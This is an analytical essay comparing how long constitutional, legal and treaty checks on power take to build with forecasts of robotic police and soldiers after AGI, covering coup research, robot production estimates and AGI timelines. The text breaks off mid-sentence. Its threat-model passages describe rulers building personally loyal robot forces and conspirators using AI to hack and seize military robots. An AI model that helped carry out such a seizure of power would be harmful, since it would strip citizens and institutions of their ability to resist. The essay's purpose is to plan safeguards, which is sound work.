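# How Long Checks on Power Take to Build, Compared With Forecasts of Robotic Police and Soldiers

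## The two times being compared

Robotic enforcement is the use of machines to arrest people, disperse crowds, stand guard or fight on a scale that lets a government keep internal order without the consent of human police and soldiers. No government has it today. Some forecasters expect it within months to a few years of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, while others expect it to take decades. The difference matters because safeguards such as constitutional amendments, laws, oversight agencies and treaties also take years to make, so they may not be ready in time.

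A check on power is a rule or body that can stop or delay a ruler's use of force, or impose consequences for it. Whether a check comes early enough depends on how long it takes to build and how long after AGI robotic police and soldiers are deployed. A check built in time might still fail against a ruler determined to break it.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

The argument that enforcers limit rulers is old. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume asked why the many submit to the few when force is always on the side of the governed. He answered that government rests on opinion. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive harmless subjects about like cattle, but he had to lead his own guards, the Mamluks or the Praetorians, "like men, by their opinion". Hume argued that a ruler cannot rely on fear alone, because one man's bodily strength reaches only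 a short way. A tyrant needs other people to frighten his subjects, and those people must follow him because they think his rule benefits them or that he has a right to it.

Political scientists have since explained much of this in terms of payment. In an influential theory from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader survives by keeping a "winning coalition" of supporters satisfied. Roff applied the theory to autonomous weapons in a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. Roff argued that oppressive regimes have always relied on human beings to terrorise their populations, and that because human beings are corruptible, jealous and fickle, the ruler has to keep at least some of them happy. Autonomous weapons don't need to be paid or kept happy.

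*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examines the "dictator's endgame", in which a mostly peaceful mass movement demands that the ruler go, the police fail to contain it, and the ruler turns to the army. It identifies 40 such crises between 1946 and 2014. The military used large-scale violence against the protesters in 19 of them. In the other 21 it did not defend the ruler. It shifted its loyalty in 15 of these, sometimes just by staying in barracks, as the East German army did in 1989, and staged a coup in six.

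Violence also often failed to save the ruler, who fell within a year in 12 of the 19 cases of repression, most often because of pressure from inside the regime. After the Polish army and police bloodily put down a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, Władysław Gomułka's colleagues in the Politburo forced him out as leader.

These numbers support the view that refusal is a real but unreliable check. Close to half the armies fired, and four of the six coups replaced one dictator with another. The sample leaves out protests that the police crushed without the army's help, so it can't show how often ordinary police officers refuse. It also covers only dictatorships. In established democracies, the check seems to work earlier, by discouraging leaders from giving the order. Soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same, which makes seizing power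 very hard.

### What obedient machines would change

A ruler today needs soldiers, civil servants and a working population, which limits the ruler's power by spreading it among many people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit by making it feasible to replace those people. Engineers could build the replacements to obey a single person, which nobody can do with human recruits. Military competition pushes governments to deploy the machines quickly, and a head of state, who is often the formal commander of the armed forces, can plausibly justify asking that they follow his orders.

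Davidson gave a concrete version in an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He said American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law, so a president who wanted to cement power illegally would get little help from them. With a loyal robot force, the president could send drones to clear a protest, probably making people go home without shooting many of them. Doing this often enough would show everyone that nothing enforces the remaining legal limits.

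People in the AI industry have made much the same argument. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave, describes the need for many people to cooperate as a natural check that advanced AI could remove. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that there could be too few "fingers on the button", allowing a handful of people to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

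The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that robots would obey one person. Their makers need not build them that way, and Davidson and his co-authors concede that there will probably be pressure to make military AI follow the law. They give three reasons to doubt that this pressure will be enough. Leaders have both the motive and the authority to push for personal loyalty. It is hard to write down what a machine should do when legitimate authorities disagree about what is legal. And in a war, or under the threat of one, governments may deploy military AI before working out the safeguards.

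Anthropic wants its own models to try to refuse, as a soldier can, to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, and tells them to think of themselves as some of the "many hands" that such a seizure has always required. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that human control over nuclear weapons, which left room for disobedience, helped to avoid a world war, and that it is unclear whether military AI systems can allow the same. Davidson and his co-authors expect resistance to weapons that can refuse orders. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves the legal judgment to human operators, and commanders may not trust a weapon that decides for itself which orders are lawful. Requiring robots to refuse unlawful orders would take a law, a contract or a military regulation, and these take time to put in place, as other checks on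 power do.

### Degrees of robotic enforcement

Robotic enforcement could come in stages, and the human check weakens by a different amount at each.

At the lowest degree, robots assist officers. People still direct the machines, perhaps remotely, but each person does the work of several. A reader who replied to Roff on Duck of Minerva described how even this could help a ruler. Riot-control robots would need fewer remote operators than the police they replaced, and supervisors could monitor the operators through digital records. The operators would be unarmed and work in a few buildings, so a small number of armed loyalists could manage many of them. Because robots take less harm, they could also use force that is less lethal, which would give a protest movement fewer martyrs. This is not full robotic enforcement, since the operators can still refuse, but a ruler has fewer people to persuade.

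The middle degree is a robotic core force loyal to one leader, alongside an army and police that remain mostly human. Forethought describes how a head of state or senior officer could build such a force as a personal guard by abusing the procurement system. The guard need not be large, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside. When the East German army stayed in barracks in 1989, that was enough to stop the ruler, who had nobody else to send. If the ruler had robots to send, soldiers would have to come out and fight, which is much more to ask of people who are unsure what their colleagues will do.

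Full replacement is the highest degree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator whose soldiers and police are all drones and robots, built never to disobey him and able to put down any revolt. Forethought adds that if AI has also taken over the civil service and the wider economy, strikes and civil disobedience might lose their force too, and the ruler could eventually do without even the allies who helped in the coup. He would then have much less reason to fear Gomułka's fate, because he would no longer need the colleagues who might push him out.

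Roff considered the objection that all this is science fiction, because leaders need large institutions and the people in them want something in return. Roff replied that nobody has yet seen a system of oppression that runs without people, so history is a poor guide to whether one would last. That seems fair, but history also gives no evidence that full replacement would be stable. The middle degree depends less on such speculation, because it resembles an ordinary coup with unusually reliable troops.

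### The lag, the head start and the building time

The enforcement lag, written L, is the time from AGI to a chosen degree of robotic enforcement. Each degree has its own lag, so any estimate has to name the degree. Machines that assist officers could be in use by the time AGI arrives, which would make their lag zero or negative. A core force needs far fewer robots than full replacement, so it should come sooner. Two people who estimate the lag at three years and thirty years may agree about robots but have different degrees in mind. A cautious planner should use the lag for the smallest force that would free a ruler from needing consent.

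The lag ends when a government has the robots in service. A prototype that can climb stairs is not enough, even with an AI that can control it. In forecasts that use Forethought's definition of "advanced AI", part of the lag is already counted, because the definition includes the skill to control robots that can fully replace soldiers. Somebody would still have to build the robots.

The head start, H, is the time between the start of work on a check and the arrival of AGI. It shrinks with every month of delay. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. If one treats those guesses as dates for AGI, a check proposed that month had a head start of five or ten years, and one proposed in December 2026 has twenty months less. Work that begins after AGI has a negative head start.

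Building time, D, is the time from the first formal proposal of a check to the day it can first be used. People often start counting only when a proposal gains momentum, which leaves out the years it spent in committee. They also stop counting at entry into force, the date a law or treaty becomes binding, when an agency may have no staff and a court may have no procedure for hearing a case.

Building a check on power can take much longer than ratifying it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reformer proposes a constitutional amendment barring the government from using armed robots on its own territory without a special court's consent. The legislature argues about it for six years, through two failed votes and an election, before passing it. The regions then ratify it in a year and a half. Setting up the court, appointing its judges and giving its inspectors access to the robots takes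 another year and a half. The building time is nine years, of which ratification, the stage newspapers would cover most closely, takes 1.5.

If the reformer made the proposal two years before AGI, H is 2. With a lag of 3, 6 or 10 years, robotic enforcement then comes 5, 8 or 12 years after the proposal.

| How one counts | Years | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 6 years | Lag of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
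| Ratification only | 1.5 | in time | in time | in time |
| Proposal to entry into force | 7.5 | too late | in time | in time |
| Proposal to first use | 9 | too late | too late | in time |

With a three-year lag, ratification would not have begun when the robots were ready. With a six-year lag, the country would have a binding amendment but no working court to apply it. Counting only the time ratification takes would make the amendment seem safe in all three cases, but that mistake would do no harm only with the ten-year lag.

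The example is also optimistic, because the amendment eventually passes. A real proposal has to get through several veto points, meaning people or bodies whose refusal stops it. Many proposals fail at one of them, so they have no building time.

### The test

In words, a check is in time if building it takes no longer than its head start and the enforcement lag put together. To see why, count the years from the day of the proposal. AGI arrives in year H and robotic enforcement in year H + L. The check is ready in year D. So the check is in time if

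D ≤ H + L

and the margin is H + L − D. In the example with a lag of three years the margin is 2 + 3 − 9, or minus four: the court opens four years late.

Both times must be measured from the same day. If reformers spend a year drafting before they make a formal proposal, that year must be subtracted from the head start. The same calculation works when the head start is negative. If work begins a year after AGI and the lag is three years, the check must be ready within two years.

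Only the sum H + L matters in the end, so one could forecast the date of robotic enforcement directly, without forecasting AGI. Estimating H and L separately is still useful because people disagree about them for different reasons. The date of AGI depends on how fast AI research moves, while the lag depends on factories, robot hardware and governments' willingness to buy. Reformers can also change H directly by choosing when to begin.

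None of the three quantities is known exactly, so the answer is usually a probability. If the three lags in the table were equally likely, the nine-year amendment would have a one in three chance of being ready in time. The quantities can also move together. A war scare might make a legislature act faster, which would shorten D, but Forethought expects the same scare to bring rushed deployment of military AI, which would shorten L. D might shorten by less than L.

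The test is also somewhat generous, because some checks work by stopping a government from buying or building robots. These checks have to be ready when the government signs the contract, which may be well before the robots enter service. Forethought sets an even stricter deadline and wants safeguards in place when AI first becomes able to give meaningful help with a coup. Some of the help it has in mind, such as hacking, propaganda and political strategy, needs no robots. For those dangers the lag may be close to zero, and a check would have little more than its head start to rely on.

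## Estimating how soon capable robots could be made in large numbers

Most of the enforcement lag is the time it takes to build the robots. Forecasts of that time range from about a year to half a century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. One may be predicting how many humanoid robots factories will make in a given year, while another is predicting when AI will no longer need humans at all.

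### Robot production today

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated output in 2025 for the research group Epoch AI.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
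| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid output is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because it started from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, as the robots can't yet do much useful work. They trust the quadruped figures more. Customers use quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance, and the cheapest cost about $1,600.

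Humanoid output has so far kept to its trend of doubling every six months. That rate quadruples output in a year, which would mean 64,000 humanoids in 2026, about 21,000 of them in the first half. The research firm Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 for that half, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and another firm counted 19,100. Chinese industry bodies counted more. One counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, and China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports another's count of more than 40,000.

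The highest count is hard to reconcile with what the two biggest makers report. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) gives a figure of about 18,000 for Unitree by mid-August, excluding humanoid-like machines on wheels, which the industry bodies may count. At the present rate of growth, a twofold error in the count would change the estimated date by only six months. Forecasters have also been raising their estimates. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that the bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's shipments this year from 28,000 to 50,000.

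### Scaling up under human management

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work. In their main scenario, this happens at the end of 2027, demand becomes almost unlimited, and funding is not a constraint. They ask how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030 under those conditions.

They first look at what wars have done to production. American fighter aircraft output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. For Soviet tanks the factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the most comparable cases, the war multiplied the yearly growth factor by between 1.4 and 2.2. Denain and Rivière assume that factories will be making humanoids at a rate of 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and that output will by then be doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5 times a year. A wartime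 boost turns 2.5 into something between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, that gives

200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million a year

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million a year

which is close to the range of 10 to 30 million that they report.

The second method starts from what a manufacturer would need, and it gives lower numbers. The first requirement is a factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In the West a new plant usually takes two years or more, though Ford converted a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Any large industrial country could find the roughly 40,000 people needed to build them and the 40,000 to 120,000 needed to run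 them.

Parts are a tighter limit. A reducer is gearing that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slower, stronger motion a joint needs. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list has six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as thighs, and four cycloidal ones, often in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so a year's output of either type would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids, even if no other customer bought any. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run out at 1.25 million humanoids, and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Cameras and batteries would not limit production.

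Reducer makers can expand production. The parts need micrometre precision, which is demanding but far easier than making chips, and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on existing plans and think a demand shock could raise it 10 to 30 times. But each robot could need three times as many reducers if other makers copy Tesla's current humanoid, which has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand.

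They judge 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Much of 2028 would be spent building factories. Machines that need fewer special parts could be made in large numbers sooner. They put quadrupeds at 8 to 15 million a year as a central estimate, and 100 to 200 million drones looks achievable.

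These numbers are cautious because they assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything, and they leave out robots that help to build robots. They are less cautious in another way, because the three years begin when robots are already capable. AGI would supply the software, but if the bodies also need years of improvement, those years must be added to the three.

### Converting car factories

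Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches far larger numbers by turning the car industry over to robots. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares the two products by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, averaging 1,500 kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, and Todd assumes that conversion is only 50% efficient:

90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg

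135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the world could reach that number in perhaps under five years. The price would fall as production grew. Solar panels became 20% cheaper with every doubling of production, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $10,000.

An estimate based on floor space is about a tenth of Todd's. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory run by the American firm Agility would make 0.09 humanoids per square foot if it gets most of the way to its target. At those rates, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year. Todd in effect assumes that a small machine needs proportionally less factory capacity than a large one, which may be wrong for a machine with many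 joints. A billion humanoids would also need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. Todd acknowledges this kind of risk and invites corrections from people who know manufacturing.

If manufacturers can't convert car factories, scaling up takes much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles every year, as Tesla's car production did in its good years. Todd guesses that help from superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, would make the scale-up two to ten times faster than any in history.

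Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, went further in a reply to Todd. He thought a wartime effort without superintelligence might raise output tenfold each year, reaching a billion robots a year after five years. He guessed it would take about a year with superintelligence in charge and governments waiving red tape. He thought a superintelligence could study the records of every leading manufacturer and plan the refit of existing factories in a week, and that six months later those factories could be making a million robots a year.

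Those first six months are at least imaginable, since Denain and Rivière estimate that converting a plant takes 6 to 10 months. The rest of Kokotajlo's year is much harder to believe. Output would have to grow from a million to a billion, and on Denain and Rivière's figures, making a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Kokotajlo argues mainly by analogy that, since SpaceX seems to get things done about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, a superintelligence should beat ordinary firms by at least as much. That is a reason to expect a large speed-up, but it doesn't show that the speed-up would be large enough to make a billion robots. A government that wanted only one million would not need the second half of the guess to be right.

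### Robots that build robots

If robots did the work of making more robots, each increase in their number could also speed up production. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how long such a workforce would take to double. They assume today's physical technology, with plenty of cheap AI to control it, and calculate the doubling time in two ways.

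One way is to ask how quickly factories could produce their own value in new factories. If a $1 billion factory produces $1 billion of machinery and buildings a year, the stock of factories can double in a year. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 from $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, evidently a slip, but only the ratio matters):

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2 years

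Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the result. Doubling would be slower because complex factories often take more than a year to build and because the calculation leaves out the cost of labour. Robots would work day and night, which roughly makes up for this. Highly capable AI managers might also get two to four times as much out of the same equipment. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that doubling would take about a year or less.

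This looks somewhat optimistic. The mines, power stations and railways that supply factories with steel, electricity and transport would have to double too, and the $5.4 trillion does not include their capital.

The other way is to ask how soon a robot would earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock does three times the hours, and with expert AI control it might be twice as productive per hour:

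$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Davidson and Hadshar think a five-month doubling time is too short. The $100,000 price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. A robot workforce that doubles in one year has to pay for new factories in one year, so that part of the cost rises tenfold. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks. Both problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their estimate to one to two years. They then halve it to about a year, because perhaps half the cost of a robot today is human mental work that AI would do almost free. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same $100,000 price but treats a doubling time of months as possible even if robots pay for their own expansion,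 and notes that outside investors could speed it up further.

Davidson and Hadshar are not certain of the one-year figure. Their main text says "on the order of a year", but their appendix, after considering how far the real world differs from the calculation, concludes "a few years, rather than months or decades". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, while the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

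Calculating the lag from a doubling time also requires a starting number and a target. If the number of robots starts at A and doubles every T years, it reaches B after T × log₂(B/A) years. The table shows the time to reach 3 million robots, a target chosen only for illustration.

| Doubling time | Starting from 100,000 | Starting from 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2 years | 8 months |
| 1 year | 4.9 years | 1.6 years |
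| 2 years | 9.8 years | 3.2 years |

The starting number of robots matters as much as the doubling time, so ordinary factories could greatly shorten the lag by supplying the first million before robots start building more robots. Doubling should also get faster with practice. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after one to five doublings of the workforce. If it takes three, the middle cell of the left-hand column falls from about five years to four.

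*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) applies the mathematics of population growth to humanoids. In its model, robot-built growth sustains itself only if each robot contributes more than one successor during its working life. A robot that lasts only a few weeks will not do that, however good its software.

### The case for a slower build-up

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about how soon AI could keep itself going without people. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robotics, thinks the chance of this within twenty years is under 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

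Lee bases his view on robots already in use. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch at a university in Virginia. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't name a missing breakthrough that would explain the delay, but he suspects that repairs, reliability problems and thin profits were enough to cause it.

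Self-driving cars are similar. Ten years ago the software of Waymo, Google's sister company, handled about 99% of situations, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Waymo now has a working product but still needs years to build cars and win approval from regulators. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cites Waymo in arguing that making a thing work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work for the first few dozen customers.

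Lee thinks humanoids are in a worse position because the body isn't ready. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. Dancing impresses people but is much easier for a robot. A prototype might also cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week, nobody will buy the robot, however well it moves. Lee expects firms to prefer cheaper specialised machines bolted to the factory floor, with a person nearby for the awkward 1% of the job. Once a humanoid with human abilities exists, he estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion of them.

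This is a serious argument, but Cotra and Lee are debating self-sufficient AI, not forecasting robotic enforcement. Self-sufficient AI would have enough factories, mines and power plants to maintain itself and grow if every human died. Cotra calls it "a pretty late milestone" and says weaker milestones probably matter more for policy. A ruler's robots could use chips made by human engineers and metal dug by human miners. Lee's point that the chip industry depends on the unwritten knowledge of thousands of people is therefore an objection to self-sufficiency, but hardly to a robot police force. If the miners and engineers went on strike, the robots already in service would keep working until they wore out.

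Some of Lee's other points are weaker when the buyer is a government. An army doesn't have to make a profit, as Starship did, and a government can exempt its own machines from the rules that hold up Waymo. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks. Standing guard may not require good hands, although arresting someone probably does.

Poor durability is harder for a government to work around. If robots spend a quarter of their time in the workshop, a force needs a third more of them. It also needs mechanics, who can refuse to work. A ruler whose robots break down every week still depends on many people, so robotic enforcement in the full sense would have to wait until robots last longer or can repair each other.

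### What the disagreement turns on

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are useless mainly because their software is poor, while Lee mainly blames their hardware. If Cotra is right, AGI would make the existing robots useful almost immediately, and the remaining delay would be the time it takes to build more of them. If Lee is right, the hardware would first need years of development.

One fairly direct way to tell whether software or hardware is limiting a robot is to have a skilled person control it remotely and see which jobs get done. Jobs the person can do through the robot need only better software, while failures suggest that the robot's body is the limit, although an awkward control system could also be at fault. For the hardware, Cotra would like to know whether anybody could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which usually falls with production.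 If nobody could at any price, it is a research problem, and it is much harder to predict when those will be solved.

Lee says he would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities and especially their cost and repairability. He would take a rapid rise in numbers, even of mediocre robots, as a sign he was wrong. The numbers are now rising about fourfold a year, which somewhat favours Cotra. But buyers who want a robot for research or display don't work it hard enough to show how long it lasts. Trials on production lines would, and China Economic Net reports that robots from the Chinese firm UBTECH have handled, sorted and inspected parts in such trials. Published figures for the hours between breakdowns would do more to settle the question than another year of shipment totals.

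The other disagreement is over how much superintelligence would speed up factories. Todd's factor of two to ten would cut Denain and Rivière's three years to between four and eighteen months. The fastest-built car plant took more than four months, so a tenfold speedup would depend on converting existing factories or on some new way of making things.

Nobody can test superintelligence yet, but people can test a weaker version of the idea. Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage in which AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. They estimate that better workers, better-run firms and former office staff moving to manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold without any robots. If firms that hand planning to AI soon start building plants in much less than six to nine months, or if reducer output grows much faster than the doubling that Denain and Rivière expect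 by 2028, a short lag becomes more believable. If AI plans well but plants still take as long to build, the delay lies in deliveries, machine installation and testing, and a cleverer planner would help less.

### When AGI might arrive

The head start depends on the date of AGI, and forecasts of that date also vary widely. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates progress on coding tasks and accounts for AI speeding up AI research. Eli Lifland's median forecast in that model for AI that can do all of an AI company's coding was mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085. Lifland also gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years.

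These dates have since moved closer. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined here, will arrive before 2028. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. They published it quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

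The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of a much larger panel. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the 50% date at 2047. The median expert thought AGI was 80% likely to come before 2100, and allowing for the other 20% moves the experts' 50% date to the late 2050s.

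The institute set a demanding test. The AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. This explains some of the gap, but probably not twenty years of it. The survey also predates METR's estimate for Anthropic, and its short-term forecasts look slow. The panel expected the best AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, and one model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. For a planner in December 2026, the early 2027-to-2028 dates deserve considerable weight, but forecasts from a single group with a record of large revisions are not enough to rule out the later dates.

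The head start and the lag are also connected, because the lag tends to be shorter the later AGI arrives. Zaccone and colleagues describe an ordinary adoption scenario, based on Morgan Stanley's projections and without robots building robots, in which the world has roughly 640,000 humanoids in use in 2030, 8 million in 2034 and a billion in 2050. If AGI arrives in 2050 in that scenario, the robots will already exist and the lag could be close to zero. If it arrives in 2028, factories will have to scale up from a few hundred thousand robots at most. Adding the latest AGI date to the longest lag therefore doesn't produce a likely forecast.

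### Four lags to plan for

The table gives four lags, counted from AGI. Three years has the best support if AGI comes within the next few years, because Denain and Rivière estimated it from factories and parts, without counting help from AI. Ten years remains possible as long as nobody has shown a humanoid that can work for months without major repairs. Several decades has the least support for enforcement robots, because Lee's fifty-year estimate is for a more demanding milestone. A lag of under a year is a guess if it means making a billion humanoids, but it is much more plausible if the government needs only a small force or can make do with drones and quadrupeds, which factories already produce in larger numbers.

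| Lag | What would have to be true | Closest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | Superintelligence follows AGI almost at once and refits existing factories, or the robots made before AGI are already enough | Kokotajlo |
| 3 years | Robot bodies are good enough when AGI arrives, and people expand factories and reducer supply at wartime speed | Denain and Rivière |
| 10 years | Bodies need several more years of work, or the workforce starts at about 100,000 and doubles every two years | The slow end of Forethought's estimate, and the fast end of Lee's 10 to 20 years |
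| Several decades | Hands and durability need a new kind of technology, and AI is slow to find it | Lee, for self-sufficient AI |

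## Estimating how many robots enforcement would take

Estimating when a ruler could rely on robotic enforcement requires knowing how many robots the ruler would need, as well as how many robots factories will make. The number needed depends on how many people the robots replace, how many hours a day each one works and how often it breaks down. The date also depends on what share of the world's robots the country can get. Any date estimated this way is an inference, because production forecasts don't predict what governments will do with the robots.

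### From officers to robots

The easiest unit to count is the post, a place where somebody must always be on duty, such as a gate or a street corner. A week has 168 hours and a guard works about 40 of them, so one post needs about four people. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, a page by students designing a security robot, also assumes four shifts, at a yearly cost of $220,000 to $570,000 per post.

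A robot needs no sleep, but it has to recharge. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of what robots can do without human control, use a 20-hour working day as an illustration. The traffic robots now on duty in the Chinese city of Hangzhou run for eight or nine hours a day, according to Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. Some of any fleet will also be in the workshop. The number of robots needed for each post is

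24 ÷ hours worked per day ÷ share of the fleet in working order

Suppose a durable robot works 20 hours a day, with 10% of the fleet under repair at any time, and a fragile one works 8 hours a day, with 25% under repair.

Durable: 24 ÷ 20 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.33 robots per post

Fragile: 24 ÷ 8 ÷ 0.75 = 4 robots per post

So a durable robot replaces three people and a fragile one replaces one, assuming each works as fast as a person. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower. This hardly matters for standing at a gate, but if robots take three times as long over each search or arrest, that work needs three times as many of them.

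### A core force of a few battalions

A few battalions, usually of several hundred soldiers each, have been enough for past coups. Replacing five battalions of 600 would mean filling 3,000 posts day and night, which would take 4,000 durable robots or 12,000 fragile ones. If opponents destroyed a quarter of the robots, the ruler would have to start with about 5,300 durable or 16,000 fragile ones.

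Factories made enough humanoids in 2025 to meet the smaller figure three times over and just meet the larger one, not counting that year's quadrupeds. A single company could supply the smaller force. eWeek's *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone* reports that AgiBot took about a year to go from 1,000 robots to 5,000, then three months to reach 10,000.

Most governments could not draw freely on world output. The United States recently banned imports of mobile robots, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, so an American force would probably have to come from American factories. Gadget Review's *Figure Claims 12,000 Humanoid Robots Per Year* reports that Figure, a Californian company, has been building 55 humanoids a week. Building 5,300 robots would take nearly two years at that rate, or a little over five months at the company's target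 of 12,000 a year.

Conspirators might not need to buy any robots. Forethought describes a group that uses AI to hack and seize robots the state's military has already deployed. For such a group, the lag would end when the military had bought, for its own reasons, as many robots as the group needed.

A government that wanted a small force of 5,000 robots could therefore get them, but they could not yet do the job.

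### Replacing a whole police force and army

Suppose a country has 180,000 police officers and 120,000 soldiers. If each post takes four people to staff, they fill 75,000 posts, which robots would have to cover on an ordinary day. In an uprising, the government would call everyone in on 12-hour shifts, so 150,000 people would be on duty at once, and a robot force would have to match that number.

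To turn these numbers into dates, we can use the low end of the scale-up that Denain and Rivière think is clearly achievable, in which output rises from 200,000 humanoids a year to 1.5 million in three years. If output grows at a steady percentage rate, factories make about 1.9 million humanoids in those three years. The last column below is based on output continuing to grow at that rate, roughly doubling each year, and the country getting 5% of the robots.

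| Force | Robots needed | Share of world output over three years | Years needed with a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable robots, ordinary day | 100,000 | 5% | 3 |
| Durable robots, uprising | 200,000 | 10% | 4 |
| Fragile robots, ordinary day | 300,000 | 16% | 4.5 |
| Fragile robots, uprising | 600,000 | 31% | 5.5 |

The largest force is six times the size of the smallest but takes less than twice as long to build, because most of the robots in a fast scale-up are built near the end.

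If output stopped growing, wear would matter much more. An older news report, reposted on a forum as *autonomous security robots roaming the streets*, gives the expected life of patrol robots made by the American firm Knightscope as three to four and a half years. A government that receives the same number of robots every year can never have more in service than that number multiplied by their lifetime. With 5% of a steady 1.5 million a year and a life of 3.75 years, the limit is

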